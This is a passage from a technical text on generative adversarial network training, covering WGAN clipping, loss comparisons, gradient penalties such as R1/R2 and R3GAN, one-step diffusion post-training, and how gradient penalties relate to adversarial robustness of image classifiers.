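A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) uses a neural network for $f$. Because its output is an unbounded score and not a probability, the usual name for this network is the critic. With the default settings of Arjovsky and colleagues, one round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 64 real images and generate 64 more.
2. Take one gradient step on the critic's weights to widen the gap between the two average scores.
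3. Clip every critic weight to the range from −0.01 to 0.01.
4. Repeat these three steps until the critic has taken five gradient steps.
5. Take one generator step that raises the critic's average score on newly generated images.

Clipping bounds the weights, so the critic's Lipschitz constant cannot exceed some $K$ that depends on the architecture. The best possible critic with a constant of $K$ would give $K$ times the Wasserstein distance, and the factor of $K$ would only rescale the generator's gradient.

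The critic takes several steps per round because the method relies on a result much like Danskin's. If $f$ is the best critic for the current generator, the gradient of the distance with respect to the generator's weights is the gradient of $-\mathbb{E}_z[f(G(z))]$ with $f$ held fixed. This isn't guaranteed if the critic is short of its maximum. With a single real point and a linear critic whose slope lies between −1 and 1, WGAN training is the game $x\delta$ again, and the payoff $|x|$ against a fresh opponent is the Wasserstein distance. If the critic only takes small steps, the generator and critic still cycle, so the new loss doesn't prevent cycling by itself.

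Arjovsky and colleagues argued that developers can and should train the critic to its optimum, because its gradients become more reliable as it improves, unlike those of an ordinary discriminator. They also argued that this would make mode collapse impossible, because collapse comes from optimizing the generator against a fixed discriminator. Taking five critic steps per generator step is a compromise that only approximates the optimum.

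The WGAN experiments used photographs of bedrooms at 64 by 64 pixels and three generators. With a standard DCGAN generator, WGAN and the ordinary GAN both produced good images. When the researchers removed batch normalization and held the number of filters constant, the ordinary GAN failed to learn, and with a fully connected generator it showed heavy mode collapse. WGAN produced recognizable samples in both cases. The critic's loss also fell as the images improved, so developers could use it to track training. The researchers compared the images by eye, without a score such as FID.

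Arjovsky and colleagues called weight clipping a "clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". If the clipping limit is large, the weights take a long time to reach it and the critic is slow to approach its optimum. If it is small, gradients can vanish in a network with many layers or no batch normalization. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, clipping at 0.01 guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most $0.01\times512=5.12$. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 but a random sign, the constant is only about 0.45. Over four such layers, the guaranteed limit is about 690, while the random-sign network has a constant no higher than about 0.04, so the same clipping value can allow a very steep critic or produce an almost flat one. Arjovsky and colleagues also tried projecting the weights onto a sphere, but saw little difference and kept clipping because it was simple and worked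 well enough. Training sometimes became unstable with Adam, an optimizer that uses momentum, so they switched to RMSProp.

### How much the choice of loss matters

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN losses, tuning each equally. All used the same architecture except one, whose discriminator had to be an autoencoder. For each loss and dataset, they tried 100 random settings of the learning rate and other hyperparameters, then retrained the best setting 50 times from different starting weights. The table shows the mean FID and standard deviation for five of the losses, excluding outlying runs. WGAN-GP replaces clipping with a penalty on the critic's gradient, and DRAGAN adds a similar penalty, applied near real images, to the original discriminator loss.

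| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| WGAN with clipping | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |

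Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. A supposedly worse loss with a large tuning budget could also overtake a better one with a small budget. But in their experiments, WGAN matched the non-saturating loss on MNIST and clearly beat it on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. On CIFAR-10, switching from the original generator loss to the non-saturating one lowered FID by 14 points, while switching from that to WGAN lowered it by only 3 more. Good settings for the non-saturating GAN also carried over between datasets more easily than those for WGAN.

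The study did not test one of WGAN's main claimed advantages. Arjovsky and colleagues reported the largest advantage for generators that ordinary GAN training could not train, but the study's shared architecture resembled DCGAN, which already worked well with ordinary GANs.

### Critics as estimates of the distance

If WGANs work because they minimize the Wasserstein distance, their critics should estimate it well. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, using two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They computed the exact distance between the sets, 41.21, by linear programming. They then trained a WGAN-GP critic on the same sets for 300,000 steps and divided the difference between its average scores on the two sets by the steepest gradient they observed, to correct for the critic's scale.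 Across a range of settings, the estimate was about a tenth of the true distance. The task is harder in a real WGAN, where the critic typically gets no more than ten training steps before the generator changes.

An estimate that is too small by a constant factor would still move the generator in the right direction, so this result alone doesn't refute the explanation. A second experiment by Stanczuk and colleagues is stronger evidence against it. They trained face generators on CelebA with another method, the c-transform, which closely matches the exact distance between a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. The faces were blurry, while WGAN-GP produced realistic ones despite its poor estimate. The WGAN-GP loss did not fall as its images improved, unlike the loss in the curves that Arjovsky and colleagues had published.

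Batch size is part of the problem. In high dimensions, two batches of different photographs are far apart even when they come from the same dataset. A batch of copies of the average face is closer to a batch of real faces than another real batch is, and a batch of cluster centers is closer still. A generator that minimizes the distance between batches therefore learns to produce averages. Larger batches would not solve this in practice. Even for a simple 20-dimensional normal distribution, Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples.

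They also blame the distance itself, which compares images pixel by pixel, so two photographs of one person in different light can be further apart than photographs of unrelated things. A variant that needs far fewer samples still produced blurry faces, which supports this view.

### Separating the loss from the constraint

WGAN changed two things at once, since it introduced a new loss and also limited how steep the discriminator could be. The example with points at 0 and $\theta$ shows what each contributes. Keep the original GAN loss, but require the discriminator's score before its final sigmoid to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The two scores can then differ by no more than $|\theta|$, and the best discriminator gives the real point $|\theta|/2$ and the generated one $-|\theta|/2$. The objective becomes

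$$-2\log\left(1+e^{-|\theta|/2}\right)$$

which falls smoothly to $-\log4$ as the points meet. Without the constraint it would stay at 0 until they coincided. So the limit on steepness is enough to bring back a gradient. The size of that gradient depends on the generator's loss:

| Generator loss, with the constraint | Gradient at distance $\lvert\theta\rvert$ | At 1 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1/(1+e^{\lvert\theta\rvert/2})$ | 0.38 | 0.007 |
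| Non-saturating | $1/(1+e^{-\lvert\theta\rvert/2})$ | 0.62 | 0.993 |
| Wasserstein | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The non-saturating loss that most GAN code uses always has a gradient between 0.5 and 1, so switching to the Wasserstein loss adds little once the Lipschitz constraint is in place.

Stanczuk and colleagues tested the same separation on a small two-dimensional example, a ring of eight clusters. They trained an ordinary non-saturating GAN and a WGAN, each with a discriminator whose layers guaranteed a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Both did better than versions without that guarantee, although the Jensen–Shannon divergence has no theoretical connection to Lipschitz functions. Lucic and colleagues' image results are less consistent. DRAGAN, which adds a penalty, had a much better FID than the non-saturating GAN on CelebA and a much worse one on CIFAR-10. Limiting the discriminator's steepness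 is the more likely source of WGAN's stability, but the effect depends on how and where a developer applies the limit.

### Wasserstein distances as an attacker's budget

Two lines of work on robust classifiers also use the Wasserstein distance, but for different purposes than WGAN, whose generator is trained to reduce the distance between real and generated images. In the first, the distance limits how far an attacker may shift the training data. In the second, the two distributions are the two classes, and the classifier is trained to push their scores apart.

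Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, developed the first, known as Wasserstein risk minimization. Their attacker replaces the data distribution $P_0$ with any distribution $P$ within a transport distance $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]$$

Here $\theta$ again stands for the classifier's weights, $\ell$ for its loss and $Z$ for a labeled example. The transport cost $c$ is the squared Euclidean distance between images, and it is infinite if the label changes. PGD gives every image the same budget, but this attacker's budget limits only the average transport cost, so it can leave most images alone and move a few a long way.

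Solving the problem for a chosen $\rho$ is intractable for deep networks. Sinha and colleagues therefore charge the attacker a price $\gamma$ for movement instead of setting a limit, which gives the Lagrangian form:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\varphi_\gamma(\theta;Z)],\qquad \varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}$$

A large penalty $\gamma$ keeps the perturbations small. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has Lipschitz constant $L$, so the loss has upward curvature of at most $L$ in any direction. If the transport cost $c$ has curvature of at least 1, subtracting $\gamma c$ adds downward curvature of at least $\gamma$. When $\gamma>L$, the attacker's problem is therefore strongly concave and has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds quickly.

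A single maximum also removes the ties that undermine the usual gradient formula for PGD training. The gradient at the worst perturbation is then exactly the gradient of $\varphi_\gamma$, and Sinha and colleagues proved that training approaches a stationary point at the normal rate for non-convex problems, apart from a small error when the inner search is inexact. The condition limits how quickly the slope changes, whereas the WGAN condition limits the slope itself, so a steep linear function would satisfy the first but not the second. The method needs smooth activations because the slope of a ReLU network jumps.

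The method also provides a certificate. For any $\gamma\ge0$, the average loss under the worst distribution within distance $\rho$ is at most $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}[\varphi_\gamma]$, plus a statistical error term when the bound must cover new data. For deep networks, that term can be too large for the bound to be useful. Since the bound covers average loss, it does not guarantee that any particular image keeps its label.

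On MNIST, the inner problem was concave for 98% of the training images. Every method compared labeled at least 99% of unaltered test images correctly. Under PGD attacks in both the Euclidean norm and the max-norm, Wasserstein risk minimization made fewer errors than one-step, iterated and PGD training with matched Euclidean budgets. When Sinha and colleagues halved $\gamma$ to train against larger perturbations, concavity failed for more than 10% of the images and the differences between methods shrank. Against large attacks, Wasserstein risk minimization did worse than training on max-norm perturbations. The theory and the advantage therefore apply to small perturbations, and the only images tested were handwritten digits.

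The same idea worked for a reinforcement-learning task, balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. With a heavier pole than in training, the robust controller kept the pole up for 334 steps on average, compared with 150 for an ordinary controller. With stronger gravity than in training, the averages were 398 and 190.

### The dual loss as a classifier

In *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020) kept more of the WGAN critic. They trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to score one class high and the other low, as a critic does with real and generated images, and classified inputs by the sign of the score.

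The dual loss is not enough for classification because it depends only on the gap between the classes' average scores, not on individual mistakes. If the positive points are at 0 and 10 and the negative points are at 1 and 9, the Wasserstein distance is 1. Scores of 0.5 for both positive points and −0.5 for both negative ones reach that maximum and classify every point correctly. But scores of −3.5 and 4.5 for the positive points and −4.5 and 3.5 for the negative ones also satisfy the Lipschitz constraint and give a gap of 1, yet misclassify half the points. Serrurier and colleagues saw the same weakness on "two moons", a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, where the classes' scores overlapped even though the classes were easy to separate.

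Their remedy adds a hinge loss, which penalizes any example that is on the wrong side or too close to the boundary. With labels $y=\pm1$, the network minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_-}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_+}[f(x)]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\,1-yf(x))\right]$$

over functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In the four-point example the average hinge penalty is 0.5 for the good scores and 2.25 for the bad ones, so the combined loss picks the right solution. Serrurier and colleagues proved that this loss is still the dual of a transport problem, one that can give extra weight to the closest pairs from opposite classes, which are the hardest to classify.

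The score also serves as a certificate. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound $m/K$ is $|f(x)|$, and no perturbation with a smaller Euclidean norm can change the answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that adversarial training offers no such guarantee, whereas a network with a known Lipschitz constant provides one with a single forward pass. They add that a certified answer is stable but may still be wrong.

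Serrurier and colleagues compared methods on the task of deciding whether a person in a CelebA image wears eyeglasses. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attacks were a one-step gradient method, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The models in the last two columns have the same constrained architecture and differ only in their loss.

| Attack | Euclidean budget | Adversarial training | Hinge loss alone | Hinge plus dual loss |
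|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.0 | 97.2 | 96.1 |
| One-step | 2 | 90.5 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| One-step | 5 | 83.0 | 37.7 | 64.0 |
| PGD | 2 | 82.0 | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| PGD | 5 | 61.4 | 34.9 | 69.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2 | 32.1 | 80.8 | 88.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 5 | 13.2 | 29.5 | 56.4 |

At the smaller budget, most of the robustness against PGD comes from the constraint, since adding the dual loss changes accuracy by only 0.1 points. At the larger budget, the dual loss roughly doubles accuracy under PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about one point. A hinge loss is zero once an example clears the margin, while the dual term keeps pushing the example's score away from the boundary. So the choice of loss has a large effect of its own in this classifier, unlike in most GANs.

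The comparison with adversarial training is less reliable. The attacks used only 500 test images, and at a budget of 5 the combined method's accuracy was lower under the one-step attack (64.0%) than under PGD (69.8%). An iterated attack should be at least as strong, so PGD was probably not well tuned. The certificate is also not strictly guaranteed, because Serrurier and colleagues normalized convolutional layers using an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, not a strict upper bound. Orthogonal layers with exact bounds can fix this.

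## Gradient penalties on the discriminator

A gradient penalty controls the discriminator's slope directly, whereas weight clipping does so only indirectly. The penalty uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to its input at chosen points, and it raises the discriminator's loss when that gradient is the wrong size. The four best-known penalties differ in where they measure the gradient and in its target size.

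| Penalty | Term added to the discriminator's loss | Where it measures the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\lVert\nabla D(\hat x)\rVert-1)^2\right]$ | Random points $\hat x$ on straight lines between real and generated samples |
| DRAGAN | $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[(\lVert\nabla D(x+\delta)\rVert-1)^2\right]$ | Real samples $x$ with small random noise $\delta$ added |
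| R1 | $\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2\right]$ | Real samples |
| R2 | $\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\left[\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2\right]$ | Generated samples |

The constants $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each penalty. WGAN-GP and DRAGAN push the gradient's norm toward 1, while R1 and R2 push it toward 0. In 2017, Roth and colleagues derived a penalty that approximates adding noise to the discriminator's inputs. Mescheder and colleagues later introduced R1 and R2 as simpler versions of it.

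### WGAN-GP

In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani and colleagues (2017) proposed WGAN-GP as a replacement for clipping. When they trained 12-layer networks on a toy dataset, the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at all three clipping limits they tried, but stayed stable with the penalty.

Gulrajani and colleagues chose a target of 1 for the critic's gradient norm because the optimal critic has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere on the line between a generated point and the real point that the optimal transport plan moves it to. The optimal plan is unknown during training, so WGAN-GP pairs real and generated samples at random and applies the penalty at a random point on the line between each pair, with a weight of $\lambda=10$. They also removed batch normalization from the critic because it makes an image's score depend on the rest of the batch,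 while the penalty treats each image separately.

To test stability, Gulrajani and colleagues generated 200 random variations on DCGAN with different depths, widths, activations and normalization, and trained each on small ImageNet photographs with the standard loss and with WGAN-GP. They counted a run as successful if its Inception score passed a threshold. This score is higher when a pretrained classifier labels individual images confidently and the labels vary across images. An ordinary DCGAN scored 7.24. At a threshold of 5, both methods succeeded on 42 architectures, WGAN-GP alone on 147, the standard loss alone on none, and neither on 11. They cautioned that they had designed the set to show where their method works.

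The two losses produced about equally good images on architectures that both could train, though WGAN-GP took longer than DCGAN on CIFAR-10. The penalty mainly widened the range of networks that researchers could train. This fits Lucic and colleagues' finding that no loss was consistently better on a network resembling DCGAN.

### The Dirac-GAN with a penalty

In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's gradient is $\psi$ everywhere, so R1 and R2 both add $\gamma\psi^2/2$ to its loss. Only the discriminator's equation changes:

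$$\dot\theta=-\psi f'(\psi\theta),\qquad \dot\psi=\theta f'(\psi\theta)-\gamma\psi$$

The new term pulls the slope toward 0 even when the generator is exactly on target. Near the equilibrium, the eigenvalues become

$$-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}$$

Their real part is negative for every positive $\gamma$, so the circle turns into an inward spiral. With $\gamma=0.2$ and $f'(0)=1/2$, the eigenvalues are about $-0.1\pm0.49i$. When both players update simultaneously with step size $h$, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by an average of

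$$\sqrt{1-h\gamma+h^2f'(0)^2}$$

For a step size of 0.1 this is $\sqrt{0.9825}$, or about 0.991, so each step shrinks the distance by about 0.9%. After 1,000 steps the players are roughly 7,000 times closer to the equilibrium than when they started. Without the penalty they would be 3.5 times as far from it as when they started.

The penalty can also be too weak or too strong. At this step size, a $\gamma$ below 0.025 does not cancel the outward drift that finite steps cause. At $\gamma=2f'(0)=1$, the square root is zero, the rotation disappears, and the distance eventually shrinks by about 5% per step. Above that value, one eigenvalue moves back toward zero. At $\gamma=10$, the distance in the slower direction shrinks by only about 0.25% per step, because the discriminator is so flat that it hardly moves the generator.

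A target norm of 1 makes it harder for training to settle at the equilibrium. The WGAN-GP penalty becomes $\lambda(|\psi|-1)^2$, which is lowest at slopes of 1 and −1. The critic therefore still has a slope of about 1 or −1 when the generator reaches the data, and this pushes the generator past the data. To bring the generator back, the critic must reverse its slope, but the penalty rises as the slope approaches 0. With $\lambda=10$ and the Wasserstein loss, a critic that takes small steps still has a slope of about 0.95 in the wrong direction when the generator has overshot by 1.

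Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP does not converge on this example. The proof behind the target of 1 doesn't apply here, because it assumes that no generated point coincides with the real point it is matched to, and at equilibrium every generated point does. DRAGAN has the same target, and Mescheder and colleagues listed it as convergent only when the data spread through the whole space. They acknowledged that WGAN-GP had still worked well in practice and left the explanation to future research.

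### What local convergence leaves unproved

Mescheder and colleagues extended the result for R1 and R2 from the Dirac-GAN to general GANs, including those whose data lie on a low-dimensional surface. They proved that training is locally convergent, meaning that both networks converge to an equilibrium at a linear rate or faster if they start close enough to it and the learning rate is small enough. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly and that the discriminator is expressive enough to detect any deviation from it.

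A real GAN starts from random weights, far from any equilibrium. The theorem does not establish how close training must come to an equilibrium for the guarantee to apply, or that it will ever get that close. Mescheder and colleagues also left open what happens when the generator cannot match the data exactly or when the dataset is finite, and both are normal in practice.

In experiments on four two-dimensional problems, R1 and R2 performed about equally well, and slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty. The experiments also included training GANs on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on photographs of faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels. Without a penalty, mode collapse set in quickly, while R1 kept training stable.

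### The relativistic loss

A penalty that stops cycling does not by itself prevent missing modes, which is the purpose of the paired loss that Sun and colleagues analyzed. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced this loss in 2018 under the name relativistic pairing GAN. If a high score means that an image looks real, the discriminator and generator minimize

$$L_D=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{D(G(z))-D(x)}\right)\right],\qquad L_G=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{D(x)-D(G(z))}\right)\right]$$

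where each generated image $G(z)$ has a real partner $x$ drawn at random. Only the difference between their scores matters.

For example, suppose a generated image scores 2 and the real image paired with it scores 5. Under the non-saturating loss, the generated image is already well past the boundary at 0, so the gradient with respect to its score is only 0.12 in size. Under the relativistic loss, the gradient depends on the gap of 3, and its size is 0.95. The generator therefore still receives a large gradient for improving an image that has crossed the boundary but scores well below a real one.

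The relativistic loss does not prevent cycling by itself. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator always gives the real point a score of 0, so the difference between the two scores is $\psi\theta$, and the players follow the same circle as before. Adding R1 or R2 gives the same eigenvalues as in the ordinary game. Huang and colleagues proved that either penalty also makes the relativistic loss locally convergent in general GANs, under assumptions like those of Mescheder and colleagues.

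### R3GAN

Huang and colleagues combined the relativistic loss with both R1 and R2 and used the combination to build a new GAN, R3GAN. They first compared four versions of the loss on Stacked MNIST, using small residual networks without normalization layers. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input.

| Loss | Modes covered, out of 1,000 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Classic loss with R1 | Diverged | – |
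| Relativistic loss with R1 | Diverged | – |
| Classic loss with R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic loss with R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |

Huang and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 100 for the relativistic loss with R1 alone, and none stabilized training. They attribute the failure to the early phase of training, when generated images are still far from real ones. R1 flattens the discriminator around the real images, but a powerful discriminator can still be very steep around the generated ones. R2 limits the slope there. Using both penalties fixed the divergence under both losses, and changing the loss then recovered the missing modes, so the experiment separates the problem of divergence from that of missing modes.

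R1 does not always need R2. NVIDIA's StyleGAN series and the large image models of Mescheder and colleagues used R1 without R2. In *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026), a discriminator that judges small patches of rendered images overpowered the generator. Applying R1 to real images prevented this. Lowering the learning rate did not, nor did spectral normalization, which limits the size of each layer's weight matrix.

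Huang and colleagues then used FFHQ, a standard set of face photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. They started from StyleGAN2, removed its special features, and rebuilt it step by step. They trained each version until its discriminator had processed 5 million real images, and kept the networks roughly the same size.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| StyleGAN2 without its special features | 12.46 |
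| With the relativistic loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
| With modern residual networks | 9.95 |
| With grouped convolutions | 7.51 |
| With wider grouped convolutions (final design) | 7.05 |

With tuned settings and training to convergence, the final design reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On CIFAR-10 it reached 1.96. Its recall on FFHQ was 0.49, compared with 0.43 for StyleGAN2, so it improved FID without reducing variety.

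Of the 5.41 points gained after the features were removed, only 0.81 came from the new loss and the rest came from the new architecture. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the new architecture possible. The step-by-step comparison doesn't test this, because it never combines the new architecture with the old loss, and the stripped version of StyleGAN2 already trained stably with R1 alone.

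The comparison does show that many older tricks are unnecessary for good images. Besides minibatch standard deviation, R3GAN drops the normalization of the noise input and the rescaling of weights to equalize learning rates. It also drops path length regularization, which makes the image change evenly as the noise changes, and the StyleGAN network that converts noise into a "style" and feeds it to every layer. R3GAN still avoids normalization layers and momentum, and Huang and colleagues report that using either often makes training fail.

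### Adversarial post-training of diffusion models

Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on large text-to-image models. Other researchers have since applied its loss and penalties to diffusion models, which are slow because they generate an image by removing noise over many steps. Adversarial training can reduce the number of steps. *Align Your Flow* (2025) uses the relativistic loss with R1 and R2 to fine-tune a fast generator already distilled from a diffusion model. *GAS* (Oganov, Bykov and colleagues, 2025) leaves the diffusion model unchanged and trains only the time steps and coefficients of its sampling procedure.

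The penalties become hard to compute at larger scale. R1 needs one backward pass to compute the discriminator's input gradient and a second, through the first, to compute how the weights affect that gradient. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* that standard tools for training large transformers, including the fast attention code FlashAttention, did not support the second pass. They needed those tools because their generator and discriminator had 8 billion parameters each.

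They replaced R1 with a penalty that needs only an extra forward pass:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(D(x)-D(x+\delta)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is a small amount of Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ in every direction. Adding it changes the score by approximately $\delta\cdot\nabla D(x)$, and the average square of that change is $s^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2$. The new penalty is therefore R1 up to a constant, as long as the noise is small enough for the discriminator to be nearly linear over that distance. Each estimate depends on the gradient in only one random direction, so it is very noisy, with a standard deviation about 1.4 times its mean. Lin, Xia and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100 and used noise variances of 0.01 for images and 0.1 for videos.

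Without this penalty, the discriminator's loss soon fell to zero and the generator produced only flat color. The model trained with it learned to generate two-second videos at 1280 by 720 pixels in one step, but training still collapsed unless the generator had first gone through a separate distillation stage.

In a comparison of images, raters preferred the one-step model to the original 25-step diffusion model for visual fidelity by 37 percentage points. They preferred the original for the structure of objects and bodies by 13 points, and for agreement with the prompt by 8. For videos, they preferred the original for structure by 39 points. Lin, Xia and colleagues suspect that one pass through the network gives the generator too little capacity, which a penalty on the discriminator would not change.

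Other video systems also use the approximation. *SeedVR2* (2025) builds on the method to restore video in one step, and *VDOT++* (2026) combines the penalty with the relativistic loss to generate videos in a few steps.

Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, measured how much the approximation worsens FID. They turned the text-to-image diffusion model SDXL into a one-step generator using only an adversarial loss. Their discriminator gives each image many scores, one for each position at several depths of a frozen, pretrained vision network. The usual form of R1 for such a discriminator averages the scores and penalizes the gradient of the average. Training with this penalty reached an FID of 12.08, compared with 14.49 for the noise approximation.

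Averaging has its own flaw, because gradients in opposite directions cancel. If two scores have gradients $g$ and $-g$, the gradient of their average is zero, and so is the penalty, however large $g$ is. Li and colleagues instead use a penalty called Jacobian R1, which is the average squared gradient of the individual scores. Because a separate backward pass for every score would take too much computation, they give each score a random sign, add the signed scores, and compute the squared gradient of the sum. In the two-score example, equal signs give 0 and opposite signs give $4\|g\|^2$, so the average is $2\|g\|^2$, which is the sum of the two squared gradients. This version lowered FID to 11.03.

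When the vision network inside the discriminator is frozen, developers can also avoid the approximation altogether. *AgentGarten* (2026) trains a video renderer with the R3GAN loss and a discriminator $D(x)=h(B(x))$, in which only the final part $h$ learns. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run an ordinary backward pass to find the input gradient $g$. Its squared norm is the exact penalty.
2. Carry $g$ forward through the frozen network $B$ to find how the features would change if the input moved in that direction.
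3. Differentiate $h$ along that change in the features, and use the result to update the weights of $h$.

No step requires a second backward pass through the large network. *AgentGarten* reports that the renderer keeps natural textures in 30-second videos where another training method loses detail. However, the two methods differ in several parts of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

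The R3GAN recipe does not stabilize every network. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a standard transformer from scratch on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, using the relativistic loss with noise-based versions of R1 and R2. Training diverged at all three penalty strengths they tried, with FIDs between 172 and 178 after 20 passes through the data.

They attribute this to the fact that the penalties don't determine which image each noise input should produce. The adversarial loss only requires the generated images to match the data as a whole, so the generator can keep drifting from one assignment of noise to images to another. Lin, Yang and colleagues therefore added a loss proportional to $\|G(z)-z\|^2$, which favors the assignment with the smallest total squared distance between the noise and the images. At the best setting, FID after 20 passes fell to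 53.9. They then reduced the weight of this loss during training, because a constant weight pulls the images toward the noise, and their largest standard-depth model finished with an FID of 2.38. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) notes that these models still suffer from vanishing gradients and rely on discriminator resets and augmented training images as well as the penalties.

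## Gradient penalties on classifiers, and adversarial training of discriminators

R1 makes a discriminator's output change more slowly around real images. Adversarial training makes a classifier's loss rise less when an attacker alters an image. For small alterations, the two effects are nearly the same. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers with gradient penalties to make them robust, and trained discriminators on adversarial examples to stabilize GANs.

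### Why a small attack acts like a gradient penalty

Suppose an attacker adds $\delta$ to an input $x$. Over a short enough distance the loss is nearly linear, so the new loss is about $L(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)$. The attacker picks the $\delta$ within the budget that makes the second term largest. Its largest value is $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, marked with a star:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

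For a Euclidean budget, the dual norm of the gradient is its Euclidean length. For a max-norm budget, it is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

If an image has two pixels and the loss gradient is $(0.3,-0.4)$, a max-norm attacker moves both pixels the full distance, with $\delta=(\varepsilon,-\varepsilon)$, and adds $0.3\varepsilon+0.4\varepsilon=0.7\varepsilon$ to the loss. A Euclidean attacker follows the gradient's direction, with $\delta=(0.6\varepsilon,-0.8\varepsilon)$, and adds $0.18\varepsilon+0.32\varepsilon=0.5\varepsilon$. The difference grows with the number of pixels. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values, and if all the gradient's entries are the same size, its L1 norm is 388 times its Euclidean length. The penalty therefore has to use the norm that matches the attacker.

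Training on worst-case perturbations is roughly the same as training on unaltered images with a penalty of $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_*$. R1 instead squares the norm and uses the gradient of the network's score, not its loss.

A squared gradient norm corresponds to an attacker who is penalized for distance instead of being held to a fixed limit. If the attacker maximizes the first-order increase in loss minus $r^2/(2\lambda)$, where $r$ is the length of the perturbation, the best length is $r=\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_*$ and the maximum is $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|_*^2$. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, used this argument to justify a squared penalty on classifiers. Sinha and colleagues also penalized their attacker for squared distance, so a squared gradient penalty is the first-order version of their method.

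Penalizing the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the score matters most on images that the network labels confidently. In a two-class network where the correct class leads by $s$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, and its gradient is the gradient of $s$ multiplied by $-1/(1+e^{s})$. At $s = 5$ that factor is only about $-0.007$, so the penalty almost disappears even if $s$ changes steeply with the input.

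### Where the approximation fails

The linear estimate ignores curvature. If the slope of the loss changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, the estimate can be too low by as much as $C\varepsilon^2/2$. With a slope of 0.1 and $C=10$, a budget of 0.01 gives a linear term of 0.001, and curvature can add another 0.0005. At a budget of 0.1 the linear term is 0.01 and curvature can add 0.05, five times as much. A penalty on the slope can therefore control small attacks and miss most of the damage from large ones. (GradAlign, a regularizer for one-step adversarial training, deals with this by keeping the gradient's direction similar throughout the budget.)

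This problem is worse in networks with ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network's scores are piecewise linear. The function $\max(0,\,100(x-0.01))$ has a gradient of zero at $x=0$ but reaches 2 at $x=0.03$. A gradient penalty at $x=0$ would be zero, and a gradient attack that started there would have no direction to follow.

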